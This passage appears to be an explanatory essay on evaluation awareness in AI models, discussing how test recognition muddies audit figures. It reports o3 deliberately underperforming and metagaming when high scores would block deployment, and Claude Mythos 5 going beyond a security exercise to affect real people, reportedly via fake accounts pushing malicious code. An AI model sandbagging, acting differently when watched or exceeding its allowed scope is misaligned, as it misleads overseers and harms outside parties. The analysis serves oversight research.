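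cheema's complaint is that the card barely estimates whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. It makes a big difference to what the scores mean. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds misconduct in 10, and awareness shaped a choice in 430 others. If the model would have misbehaved in those 430 at the same rate as in the remaining 570, the true figure is about 1.8 percent instead of 1 percent. If awareness was all that prevented misconduct in every one of them, it is 44 percent. The second case is far-fetched, but the audit alone doesn't exclude it.

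Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, either. In the scenario where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 percent of samples in the late training version of o3 to 54.5 percent in the released model, and the share in which o3 deliberately did badly rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely, but acknowledges that one limitation of this argument is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

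The possibility that a model recognises a test has already made one set of results hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from a greater ability to recognise a test. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing whether the newer models behave just as well when they believe the situation is real.
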